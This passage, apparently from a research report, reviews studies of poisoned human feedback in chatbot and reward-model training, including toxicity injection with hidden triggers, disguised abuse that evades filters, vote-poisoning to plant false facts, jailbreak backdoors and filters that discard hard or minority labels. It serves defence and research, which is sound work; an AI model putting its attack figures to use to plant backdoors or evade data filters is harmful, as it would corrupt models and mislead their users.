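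Against the targeted attack, Trim-K's precision and recall were both 42%. Trimming reduced the share of flipped pairs from 30% to about 25%, but the model ended up further from the clean one than with no defence. Trim-K had discarded many influential correct pairs and left most of the flips. In smaller tests with 20% targeted flips, Yang and colleagues chose *K* by comparing the results with a clean model. Without the penalty, removing nothing was the best choice in eight of nine runs.

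The last row of the table shows that a method's results against random flips may not predict its results against a targeted attack. The correction was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack.

### Accuracy hides flipped labels

The standard check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. This measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, which random label flips affect first.

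Suppose 90% of honest users prefer response A. An ideal reward model would learn a reward gap of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, only 74% of them favour A, and the gap shrinks to 1.05, less than half its original size. A still ranks first, so the accuracy on this pair doesn't change.

Wu tested this by swapping between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic-HH, then measuring the reward models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The average gap halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). These swaps were in addition to any errors already in the dataset. The table compares the ideal gap from the example with the measured fall in DeBERTa's accuracy.

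| Labels swapped | Ideal gap in the example | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

An ideal model's gap would halve at 25% corruption or sooner, so this calculation doesn't explain Gemma's result. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to tell.

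With 30% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, but DeBERTa reversed its ranking of about 20% of the test pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps instead of a random 30%, the model reversed about 40%. A reward-gap filter would have trouble detecting these swaps, because a pair with a small positive gap has only a small negative one after the swap.

The damage also made the reward models worse at choosing responses. Wu had each one pick the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, then graded the picks with a model trained on the unswapped labels. When half the labels were swapped, picking the top-scoring response was no better than picking one at random. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so to a developer watching those scores, the responses would have seemed to improve steadily.

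Annotators may not notice swaps either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 crowdworkers chose between two responses and had to explain their choice. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 18 times. Asking people to confirm their choices is therefore a weak safeguard, at least if they can't see both responses again.

A developer who relies on accuracy could easily miss a serious attack. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of about 67%, the 95% margin of error is roughly three points, which is larger than the drop Wu measured with 20% of labels swapped. If the test labels come from the same users, accuracy will drop further, but the developer can't tell whether trolls or ordinary disagreement caused the drop.

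Wu found that comparing predictions pair by pair with those of a model trained on the original labels was more sensitive. It detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them. This method requires a reference model trained on trusted labels. Judging whether a reward gap is too small also requires one, because the normal gap varies between models. Accuracy is an equally poor way to judge a filter. In Wu's data, accuracy differed by only 1.6 points between 20% and 10% swapped labels, so a filter could halve the corruption while barely changing accuracy.

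## Poisoned feedback that looks ordinary

Most of the recall figures so far were measured on trolls who ignored the filter. But recall depends on the bad examples as much as on the filter. An attacker who knows how the filter works can send poisoned feedback that looks ordinary, and the same filter will miss more of it.

### Why past trolls are a poor test

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 bad messages from earlier trolls, and the filter flags 800 of them. The measured recall of 80% is probably too high even for new trolls who behave like the old ones, because the collection contains only messages that somebody noticed. Messages that people overlook are likely to be hard for a filter to detect too.

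The figure is much less accurate for an attacker who can guess the filter's decisions. Suppose the attacker drafts 1,000 similar messages, guesses right about 90% of the time, and sends only those they expect to pass. The filter would flag 80 of the messages sent and miss 180, so recall would be 31%, even though the filter is the same. Helpers would write as before, so the false-positive rate would stay the same and precision would fall too.

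A fresh random sample of unflagged feedback would reveal the problem only if the people who check it can recognise the disguised examples.

### Disguised abuse

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, measured how much recall a filter loses when attackers adapt to it. They simulated a developer who regularly retrains a chatbot to imitate the human side of its recent conversations. Automated attackers joined some of these conversations and wrote toxic messages. The messages had no labels, so recall here is the share of toxic messages that a filter flags.

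Recall varied widely between filters. Perspective API, Google's public toxicity classifier, caught only 17.3% of the toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.9, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5. Their own filter, trained on several kinds of toxic comment, caught 96.7% of the toxic messages sent to one chatbot, while a version trained only on insults caught 70.1%. A developer whose training data covers only one kind of abuse may therefore miss many messages of other kinds.

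Even the 96.7% figure overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers had used the same classifier to select the attackers' most toxic messages, which made them easy for it to detect. On Wikipedia comments, the classifier's recall was 65.9%.

The next table shows how often DD-BART, the smaller of two chatbots, gave toxic replies after retraining, with attackers in 30% of the conversations. The adapting attackers disguised their messages but had no access to the developer's filter. A hidden trigger is a word that makes a poisoned chatbot abusive when it would otherwise behave normally.

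| Toxic replies to | Filter on the training data | Attackers ignore the filter | Attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxic messages | none | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| toxic messages | researchers' own | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| toxic messages | Perspective API at 0.5 | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| messages with the trigger | none | 89.6% | 61.6% |
| messages with the trigger | researchers' own | 0.02% | 46.6% |
| messages with the trigger | Perspective API at 0.5 | 0.7% | 38.7% |

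The researchers' filter prevented about 90% of the toxic replies to toxic messages when attackers ignored it, but only 35% when they adapted to it. Disguise weakened the general attack slightly and the trigger attack a good deal, but once the developer used a filter, both disguised attacks were far more successful than undisguised ones. Filtering the chatbot's replies as well as its training data reduced the 36.7% to 18.2%.

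Adapting didn't always work. In a trigger attack on the other chatbot, a version of BlenderBot, the disguise got past the developer's filter only 16.5% of the time, and the filtered chatbot gave toxic replies to 2.8% of messages with the trigger.

Both chatbots were small even by the standards of 2023, and other chatbots played the honest users. Weeks and colleagues also didn't model users' records, so the study can't show how well a per-user filter would have worked. In the general attack, the attackers wrote abuse at every opportunity within a conversation, which might have made their records easy to spot.

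### When incomplete recall is enough

Before the attackers adapted, the filter almost eliminated the trigger but not general toxicity. Weeks and colleagues explain that a filter only has to catch enough examples to break the link between the trigger and abuse, whereas even a few toxic examples can make a chatbot more toxic in general. Their results for unfiltered attacks on DD-BART support this:

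| Conversations with attackers | Toxic replies to toxic messages | Toxic replies to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 48.8% |
| 10% | 37.8% | 74.8% |
| 30% | 60.5% | 89.6% |

A filter with 96.7% recall misses 3.3% of toxic messages. If attackers are in 30% of conversations, the missed messages are roughly equivalent to an unfiltered attack on 1% of conversations. Based on the first row, we would then expect toxic replies to 9.6% of toxic messages and 0.1% of messages with the trigger. The measured rates were lower, at 5.9% and 0.02%, but toxic replies were still far more common after toxic messages than after messages with the trigger.

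This advantage disappears when the filter misses too much poisoned feedback. After the attackers adapted, the trigger worked 46.6% of the time despite the filter, about as often as when an undisguised attack poisoned 5% of conversations.

A toxicity filter is even less suitable when the developer collects harmful text on purpose. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), malicious annotators added a secret word to harmful prompts and marked the more harmful response as better. Honest annotators also write harmful prompts, because the developer wants the model to learn which responses to avoid. Harmful text in this data is therefore weak evidence that an annotator is trolling.

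### Learning from the flagged examples

Filters normally discard the examples they flag, but the defence that Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Optimus* uses them for training. A language model flags toxic replies in the training data, and the developer replaces each one with a safe reply. After training the chatbot on the repaired data, the developer applies DPO to pairs in which the safe reply is chosen and the toxic one is rejected. The chatbot can then learn to avoid toxic replies in general, including kinds that the filter often missed.

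In one test, 30% of the training examples for a Llama 2 chatbot were toxic, and the chatbot gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages. Removing the examples that the classifier flagged lowered this rate only to 28.2%, even though the classifier had an F₁ of 0.91. The full procedure lowered it to 1.2%, below the 8.8% measured after training on clean data.

Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the adaptive attack of Weeks and colleagues on DD-BART. Toxic messages got toxic replies 54.8% of the time without a defence, 18.1% with filters on both training data and replies, and 0.6% with Optimus. Weeks and colleagues had designed the attack to evade older classifiers, so this was a fairly easy test of Optimus. In a harder test, attackers with full access to the Optimus classifier reduced its recall by 52%, but the chatbot gave toxic replies only 7.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% after training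 on clean data.

The claim that Optimus tolerates "extreme biases" in its classifier holds only if the classifier still catches a reasonable share of the most common kind of poison. The researchers lowered recall to 15% for one of three kinds of toxicity at a time. When they did this for biased opinions or for replies that ignored signs of distress, the chatbot's overall rate of toxic replies stayed near or below 13.1%. When they did it for replies that agreed with a toxic remark, the most common kind, the overall rate was 46.0%, compared with about 60% without a defence.

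### Votes that teach a false fact

Optimus can't learn from poison that its toxicity classifier never flags. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The user prompts the chatbot so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. When the developer trains on these votes, the false answer can become more likely for other users.

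The researchers simulated such votes and trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One set of votes supported the claim that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. On multiple-choice questions about invented things, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

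For fake financial news, 100 poisoned votes were enough for a measurable effect. Even when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoned votes. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned votes, not on their share of the data.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For invented things and fake news, the model went back to its original answers in most settings. In a preliminary test with half of the 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks. The main experiments used a method that trains on single votes. With DPO, the reported effect was only 11% in multiple-choice questions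 and 5% in open-ended answers.

As with preference pairs, a filter for troll-like utterances has nothing to flag here, because the chatbot wrote the answer and a thumbs-up is normal feedback. Cross-validation may not help either. Hardly anyone else votes on answers about wags, so the attacker's votes are the majority on that subject, and the checking models can learn them much as they learn the labels of gaslight trolls. A ready-made reward model might detect a false claim about geography, but it has no data on whether a stock index fell this morning.

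The user's record might still contain useful signals, although Hillel and colleagues did not test any filter:

- The user votes many times on one obscure subject.
- The user's prompts are near-copies of each other, or already contain the answer that the user then rewards.
- The rewarded answers contradict what the chatbot says when the developer asks the same question in a new conversation.
- Several new accounts reward the same claim, and nobody else mentions it.

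Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation. A teacher who spends an afternoon testing the chatbot on one topic could match the first two, and a user who corrects an outdated fact would match the third. The signals are therefore better for choosing which feedback people should check than for removing feedback automatically. A developer who separates feedback from user IDs for privacy would also have to calculate the signals before separating them.

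### Poisoned pairs with correct labels

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, studied poisoned preference pairs whose labels are right, so a well-informed reviewer who could spot a vote for a false claim would find no wrong vote here. The attacker slightly alters one image in each pair. People still see an ordinary picture, but the part of the model that analyses images processes it much like a picture of something else. People choose the altered image because the other one is worse, and training then teaches the model to favour the hidden content.

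Poisoning 2% of pairs in this way raised the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5's fruit pictures that contained strawberries from 6% to as much as 97%. In a small blind test, reviewers flagged only 1 of 120 poisoned pairs as anomalous, and they judged the altered image better in 92% of pairs. Reviewers rechecking the labels would therefore approve most of the poisoned pairs. Trim-K's guarantee wouldn't apply either, because it covers only flipped labels.

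Duan and colleagues then tested six statistical detectors. The next table shows results for four of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. The last three columns apply the precision formula to 10,000 pairs, 300 (3%) of them poisoned.

| What the detector looks for | Recall | Poisoned pairs flagged | Good pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen image far from the average (Mahalanobis distance) | 23.8% | 71 | 485 | 12.8% |
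| Low reward for the chosen image | 8.6% | 26 | 485 | 5.1% |
| Small or negative reward gap | 4.5% | 14 | 485 | 2.7% |
| Chosen image easy to isolate from the others (isolation forest) | 2.6% | 8 | 485 | 1.6% |

The last two detectors fell below the baseline of 3%. The better of the two reward-based detectors caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, and about 19 of every 20 pairs it flagged would be good. The best detector overall would leave 229 of the 300 poisoned pairs in the data. Duan and colleagues warn that its result may be too favourable, because different image generators produced the poisoned and clean pictures, and the detector may have partly recognised the generator. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every detector caught less than 7% of the poisoned pairs.

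The attacker in this study must know the model's image encoder in detail and be able to submit pictures for rating. An attacker can change a picture in many small ways that people don't notice, but can probably make fewer such changes to a short text. So we can't assume that the detection rates would be the same for chatbots.

### How many examples have to survive

To get *S* poisoned examples past a filter with recall *r*, an attacker has to send about *S*/(1 − *r*). The table uses *S* = 100, the number of votes that had a measurable effect in the fake-news test. The last column assumes that each account can submit at most ten examples.

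| Recall on this attacker's examples | Examples to send | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 121 | 13 |
| 31% | 145 | 15 |
| 70.1% | 334 | 34 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 96.7% | 3,030 | 303 |

Raising recall from 90% to 96.7% triples the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. But if disguising the examples lowers recall from 96.7% to 31%, the attacker needs only 145 instead of 3,030.

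A low residual contamination rate can hide this risk. If a developer has a million examples and 1,000 are poisoned, a filter with 90% recall leaves 100 poisoned examples. Residual contamination is then only about 0.01%, but 100 examples may be enough for the attack to work. For this kind of attack, the developer should estimate the number of surviving poisoned examples on each subject as well as their share of all data.

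Without a limit per user, one account could send all the poisoned feedback. The developer has to count every submission toward the limit, including those the filter removes. If only accepted examples counted, ten accounts could keep sending examples until ten from each had passed, and a better filter would no longer increase the number of accounts an attacker needs.

The assumption that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples may not hold for every attack. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 0.5% of the labels was enough to mislead a reward model when the secret word appeared, but affecting the final chatbot took about 5%. The share also seemed to matter more than how many poisoned prompts the model saw during training. If 5% of the filtered data had to be poisoned, an attacker facing a million clean examples would need to get about 53,000 poisoned ones past the filter. With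 90% recall and ten submissions per account, that would take roughly 53,000 accounts instead of 100.

The two attacks had different aims, which may explain part of the difference. Rando and Tramèr's secret word had to unlock harmful answers on any subject, but 3% was enough when they restricted the attack to one subject. Hillel and colleagues only had to change the answers to a few questions, and they did not test whether 100 votes would still work among a million. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that attackers can need less poisoned data if they poison more than one stage of training, so a developer who tests each stage separately may overestimate how much an attack requires.

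## Losing legitimate hard examples

A developer could use a stricter filter to catch disguised poison, but it would also remove more good feedback. The good labels it would be most likely to remove are those on examples that are hard for models, which are often the most useful for training.

A helper might correctly label the remark "You speak so well for someone from that estate" as unsafe. Because the remark contains no rude word, a model might give it only a 15% probability of being unsafe, so the label gets a trust score of 0.15. A troll's "safe" label on an obvious insult can get the same score.

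Training changes a model most where its prediction is furthest from the label. With the usual loss, −log *f*, where *f* is the trust score, the change in the model's output is proportional to 1 − *f*. This is 0.85 for the estate remark and 0.04 for "Shut up, you worthless cow", which is correctly labelled unsafe and which the model already recognises as unsafe with 96% probability. One training step on the estate remark therefore moves the model's output about 21 times as far as a step on the insult. A false label with a low trust score moves the output just as far in the wrong direction, so the developer can't keep every difficult example.

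### Majority and consensus filters

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) used cross-validation with three simple classifiers: a decision tree; a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example; and a linear machine, which adds up weighted features. Brodley and Friedl hoped that different kinds of classifier would get different examples wrong, so that at least one might correctly label a hard example that the others mislabelled. As with the committees of reward models, a majority filter removes an example if more than half of the classifiers predict a different label, and a consensus filter removes it only if all of them do.

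Brodley and Friedl call discarding a good example an E1 error and keeping a bad one an E2 error. P(E1) is therefore the false-positive rate, and P(E2) is 1 minus the recall. Suppose that each of *m* classifiers makes these errors with probabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂, independently of the others. For a majority filter,

P(E1) = Σ C(*m*, *j*)·*e*₁ʲ·(1 − *e*₁)ᵐ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs over every *j* greater than *m*/2, and C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* classifiers out of *m*. P(E2) has the same form with *e*₂. For a consensus filter,

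P(E1) = *e*₁ᵐ and P(E2) = 1 − (1 − *e*₂)ᵐ.

For three classifiers with *e*₁ = 0.2 and *e*₂ = 0.3, the majority filter discards a good example with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104 and keeps a bad one with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The consensus filter discards a good example with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 but keeps a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong.

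| Filter | Good labels discarded | Bad labels kept | Precision | Residual contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 180 | 30 | 28% | 4.0% |
| Majority of three | 94 | 22 | 46% | 2.6% |
| Consensus of three | 7 | 66 | 83% | 6.9% |

Brodley and Friedl measured both errors on five datasets. They asked experts which classes people tend to confuse, then swapped some of the labels between those classes. The table shows the results when each label in those classes had a 20% chance of being swapped. Each cell gives the share of good labels discarded, then the share of bad labels kept.

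| Dataset | One classifier | Majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover seen by satellite | 24%, 24% | 20%, 18% | 7%, 42% |
| Credit card approval | 20%, 30% | 25%, 32% | 7%, 59% |
| Images of country roads | 35%, 29% | 30%, 28% | 13%, 41% |
| Images of buildings outdoors | 14%, 25% | 8%, 18% | 1%, 33% |
| Severity of bush fires | 35%, 25% | 36%, 21% | 21%, 36% |

Only the swapped labels count as bad here, so some of the discarded "good" labels may have been wrong from the start.

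They advise using a consensus filter when data is scarce and a majority filter when it is plentiful, because losing some data matters less when there is plenty. Majority filters did better on average in their tests, which suggests that the bad labels consensus filters kept did more harm than the good labels majority filters removed. On the land-cover data in the table, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 76.5% accurate without a filter, 82.8% with the consensus filter and 85.0% with the majority filter.

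### When classifiers make the same mistakes

The single classifier on the credit data happened to have the same error rates as those in the worked example, 20% and 30%. According to the formula, a consensus of three such classifiers should discard 0.8% of the good labels, but the measured figure was 7%. The other two classifiers were less accurate on this data. Even if each had disagreed with 35% of the good labels, though, independent errors would have raised the figure only to about 2.5%, so the classifiers probably made many of the same mistakes.

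In the extreme case, all three classifiers are wrong about exactly the same examples. They then always give the same vote, so both filters have the error rates of a single classifier.

Classifiers are most likely to make the same mistakes on hard examples. Suppose that one good example in ten is hard, and that each classifier misclassifies about 90% of the hard ones and 12% of the rest. Each classifier still misclassifies about 20% of good examples overall, but the consensus filter now discards 7.4% of them instead of 0.8%, and nearly all the discarded examples are hard. If three safety classifiers had all learned to detect rude words, all three would label the estate remark safe, and the second and third labels would add almost no information to the first.

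Adding many more classifiers doesn't solve this problem. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, using labels that researchers had rechecked twice. All 66 of the classifiers trained on labelled images disagreed with the ImageNet label on the same 1,892 photographs. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs, so unanimous disagreement was a strong warning sign. But the other 39%, or about 740 photographs, were labelled correctly. If 66 classifiers each made independent errors on 20% of good examples, they would almost never all be wrong about the same one.

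A filter can remove nearly all of a class when its examples are all hard, as happened with the fire data. Each example was a day in north-west Victoria, Australia, rated from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire). Before Brodley and Friedl swapped any labels, their majority filter removed 95% of the days with a fire and only 16% of the days without one. It kept an average of 0.1 of the seven days in the most severe class.

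A decision tree trained on the remaining data was nevertheless more accurate, at 70.6% compared with 62.0%. About 70% of the days had no fire, so a model that nearly always predicted "no fire" scored well. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements couldn't distinguish severity levels or that the ratings were too subjective, so some of the discarded labels may have been poor. Even so, the remaining data would be unsuitable for training a fire warning system. Counting the flags separately for each label would reveal the problem.

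### Filtering when everyone is a helper

SafetyMix includes a test with no trolls, where every label is correct and a filter can only do harm. The classifier of Ju and colleagues had an error rate of 4% without a filter. The rate rose to 5% with per-example removal and with per-user plus per-example removal, and to 6% with per-example flipping and with per-user removal. It stayed at 4% with soft bootstrapping and with PURR.

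A difference of one point could easily be chance, but none of the six methods did better than 4%, and four did worse. The harm could be greater for a public chatbot, where helpers also report subtle insults, which the test set lacked.

Before Brodley and Friedl swapped any labels in the outdoor-scene data, majority filtering also lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 96.2% to 94.6%, while consensus filtering lowered it only to 95.8%. But at the highest noise level they tested, majority filtering raised accuracy from 76.5% to 89.0%. If the share of trolls changes from month to month, a developer would therefore have to check with each new batch whether filtering still helps.

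### Telling hard examples from wrong labels

To test whether a filter can separate hard examples from mislabeled ones, researchers need to know which examples are hard and which labels are wrong. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, controlled both in datasets of small photographs in 200 classes. They assigned each class one of five levels of hardness and one of five levels of label noise, in every combination. The hard classes had fewer photographs in one dataset and more varied photographs in another. In a third, they altered photographs slightly so that a trained model placed them closer to another class.

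Harder examples and noisier labels both raised the training loss and lowered the model's confidence. A filter based on loss or confidence will therefore remove hard examples along with mislabeled ones.

Forouzesh and Thiran propose a measure called static centroid distance. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers before it chooses a class. The centroid of a class is the average of these lists over all photographs with that label. The measure is the distance between a photograph's list and the centroid for its label. They calculate it when the network first reaches 50% accuracy on its training data. By then, the lists for photographs from a hard class have begun to move closer together, but the list for a dog labelled "cat" still tends to be far from the lists for cats. The distance increased with label noise but not with hardness.

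Their filter combines this distance with the share of training passes in which the network predicted the given label, and sorts the examples into easy, hard and mislabelled groups. The table compares it with three older filters on the dataset whose hard classes had fewer photographs. Before filtering, 80% of the labels were correct.

| Filter based on | Wrong labels removed | Hard examples kept | Correct labels after filtering | Accuracy of the final model |
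|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the label during training | 88% | 0.3% | 95% | 25.3% |
| Total loss during training | 52% | 12% | 88% | 30.3% |
| An earlier centroid distance and a measure of prediction error | 30% | 73% | 77% | 32.1% |
| Static centroid distance and agreement during training | 46% | 61% | 83% | 34.9% |

The cleanest dataset produced the worst model. The filter in the third row left a larger share of wrong labels than there was before filtering, yet the model trained on its output was almost seven points more accurate than the first row's. The first filter removes about half the data by design, but it kept only 0.3% of the hard examples, while removing a random half would have kept about 50%. The test set contained all the classes equally, so deleting the rare ones greatly reduced accuracy.

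On the other two datasets, the filter based on total loss removed more of the wrong labels than the new filter did (63% compared with 43%, and 97% compared with 68%). It also led to slightly more accurate models, by 0.2 and 0.9 points. The new filter's main advantage is that it did reasonably well on all three kinds of hardness, which matters because a developer won't know which kind the data contains.

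The method would probably not work as well on safety labels. Photographs of cats resemble one another, but messages labeled "unsafe" include threats, slurs and polite condescension. The estate remark could be far from the average unsafe message even though its label is correct.

Another option is to track how a model's predictions change during training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that predictions mostly differed from wrong labels throughout training, while predictions for hard but correctly labeled examples were more mixed. Entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, could not separate mislabeled examples from hard ones on its own.

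These experiments all used images. Chibane and colleagues include text in their benchmark of 19 datasets, where the wrong labels come from imperfect labelling rules instead of random flips. This makes the errors more realistic, because such rules err most on the kinds of example they cover poorly. But the benchmark doesn't identify which examples are hard, only which labels are wrong, so it can't be used to measure how many hard examples a filter loses.

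### Rare examples and minority judgements

Rare examples also cause problems for methods that adjust training for wrong labels instead of removing examples. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analysed such methods, including loss correction, which uses the known chance that a label is wrong. Suppose this chance is 30%, and two of the three users who label an unusual insult wrongly call it safe. A model that memorises the labels will give "safe" a probability of 67%. Loss correction raises this to (0.67 − 0.3)/0.4, or about 92%, which makes the mistake worse.

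If very similar messages have only three labels between them, most of the labels will be wrong 22% of the time. With 25 labels, this happens less than 2% of the time. Liu proves that the correction very probably helps with common examples but has a substantial chance of failing on rare ones. A model that checks a withheld label has the same problem if it has seen only two or three similar messages, though the proof doesn't cover removal filters. Liu warns that rare examples may come from historically disadvantaged groups, who would then bear more of the errors.

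Some of their labels may not be errors. Suppose one user in ten lives on the housing estate, and these residents consistently label the remark about speaking well as unsafe. Most other users take it as a compliment and label it safe, so a model trained on all the labels will predict "safe". The residents' labels then look like organised trolling, because they repeatedly contradict the model on a single subject.

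Filters that score annotators often remove dissenters instead of spammers, as Fleisig and colleagues found. Further tests with simulated spammers help explain why. The filters were good at finding spammers who clicked at random, but most struggled with those who always gave the most common answer, because these spammers often agree with the majority. Someone with an unusual but sincere opinion can easily score worse than a spammer of this kind. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings drifted away from those of the honest participants.

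Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate dissent from spam by allowing each group of annotators its own correct label for an item. In their model, an annotator either gives their group's label or spams, and the model estimates how often each annotator spams. In the estate example, residents who agree with one another would count as reliable even though they disagree with everyone else.

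The researchers tested this on 150 simulated annotators, 20% of them from a minority group, with five ratings per item. The model's reliability estimates correlated with the annotators' true reliability at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has one correct label.

Inferring a small minority's labels takes many more ratings per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five ratings per item were enough to infer its labels with 92% accuracy. At 10%, the model would have needed more than 15. If raters are assigned at random, 59% of items with five ratings will have none from a group that makes up 10% of annotators.

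On real data, the method improved predictions of how different groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think the disagreements about offensiveness did not follow the groups they used, which were based on age, race, gender and education.

The model also needs each user's group, so a developer would have to collect personal data or infer the groups from users' behaviour. Inferring them is risky when there are trolls, because twenty accounts that consistently label insults about the estate safe would also form a group, and the model would treat their shared label as that group's sincere judgement. Agreement within a group can show that its members aren't clicking at random, but not that they are honest. The developer still has to decide whose judgement the chatbot should follow, ideally by asking some of the people the disputed messages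 describe.

### Removing, relabelling, down-weighting or reviewing

A developer doesn't have to delete what a filter flags. The next table uses the same 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, and the same majority filter, which flagged 78 wrong labels and 94 correct ones. The table assumes only two possible labels and human reviewers who make no mistakes. In the down-weighting row, each flagged example counts as half an example.

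| Treatment of the 172 flagged labels | Correct labels in training | Wrong labels in training | Share wrong | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Remove | 806 | 22 | 2.6% | 0 |
| Flip | 885 | 115 | 11.5% | 0 |
| Down-weight by half | 853 | 61 | 6.7% | 0 |
| Review and correct | 978 | 22 | 2.2% | 172 |

Flipping the flagged labels leaves more wrong labels than doing nothing, because fewer than half the flags are right. Suppose, as before, that keeping a bad example does ρ times as much harm as losing a good one. Compared with removal, a correct flip gains one good example and a mistaken flip adds one bad example, so flipping is better only if the probability that the label is wrong exceeds ρ/(1 + ρ). If ρ is 4, the developer should keep labels with less than a 20% chance of being wrong, flip those above 80% and remove the rest.

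At 83% precision, the consensus filter's flags would barely qualify for flipping. Brodley and Friedl suggest something similar as future work, relabeling an example if all the classifiers agree on another class and discarding it if they all reject the label but disagree about the right one. Mistakes shared by the classifiers would lower the precision, though, and flipping the estate remark's label would teach the model that the remark is safe.

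Down-weighting takes no human time and lets hard examples keep some influence, but it does the same for false labels. Soft bootstrapping, which softens every label, has the same trade-off. It was harmless without trolls, but against standard trolls its error rate was twice that of the best filter.

A developer can also keep the text of a flagged example, discard its label, and train with a method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled data. Forouzesh and Thiran tried this on two image datasets with naturally occurring errors. The method needed so much computing time that they stopped training early, and the resulting models were less accurate than those trained only on the filtered data.

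Review is the only option in the table that keeps the good labels among the flagged examples without also keeping the bad ones. Whether or not the flag was right, each check leaves the developer with one correctly labelled example, while removal leaves none. Review is therefore better than removal whenever a check costs less than a correct label is worth. Hard examples are worth more than average, so checking flags may be a better use of money than labelling random messages.

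This depends on reviewers who can recognise a hard example. Someone who sees the estate remark without its context, or who hears it as a compliment, may confirm the filter's mistake. If the budget covers reviewing only some of the flags, the developer could start with users whose other labels mostly match the model's predictions, since their disputed labels are the most likely to be correct.
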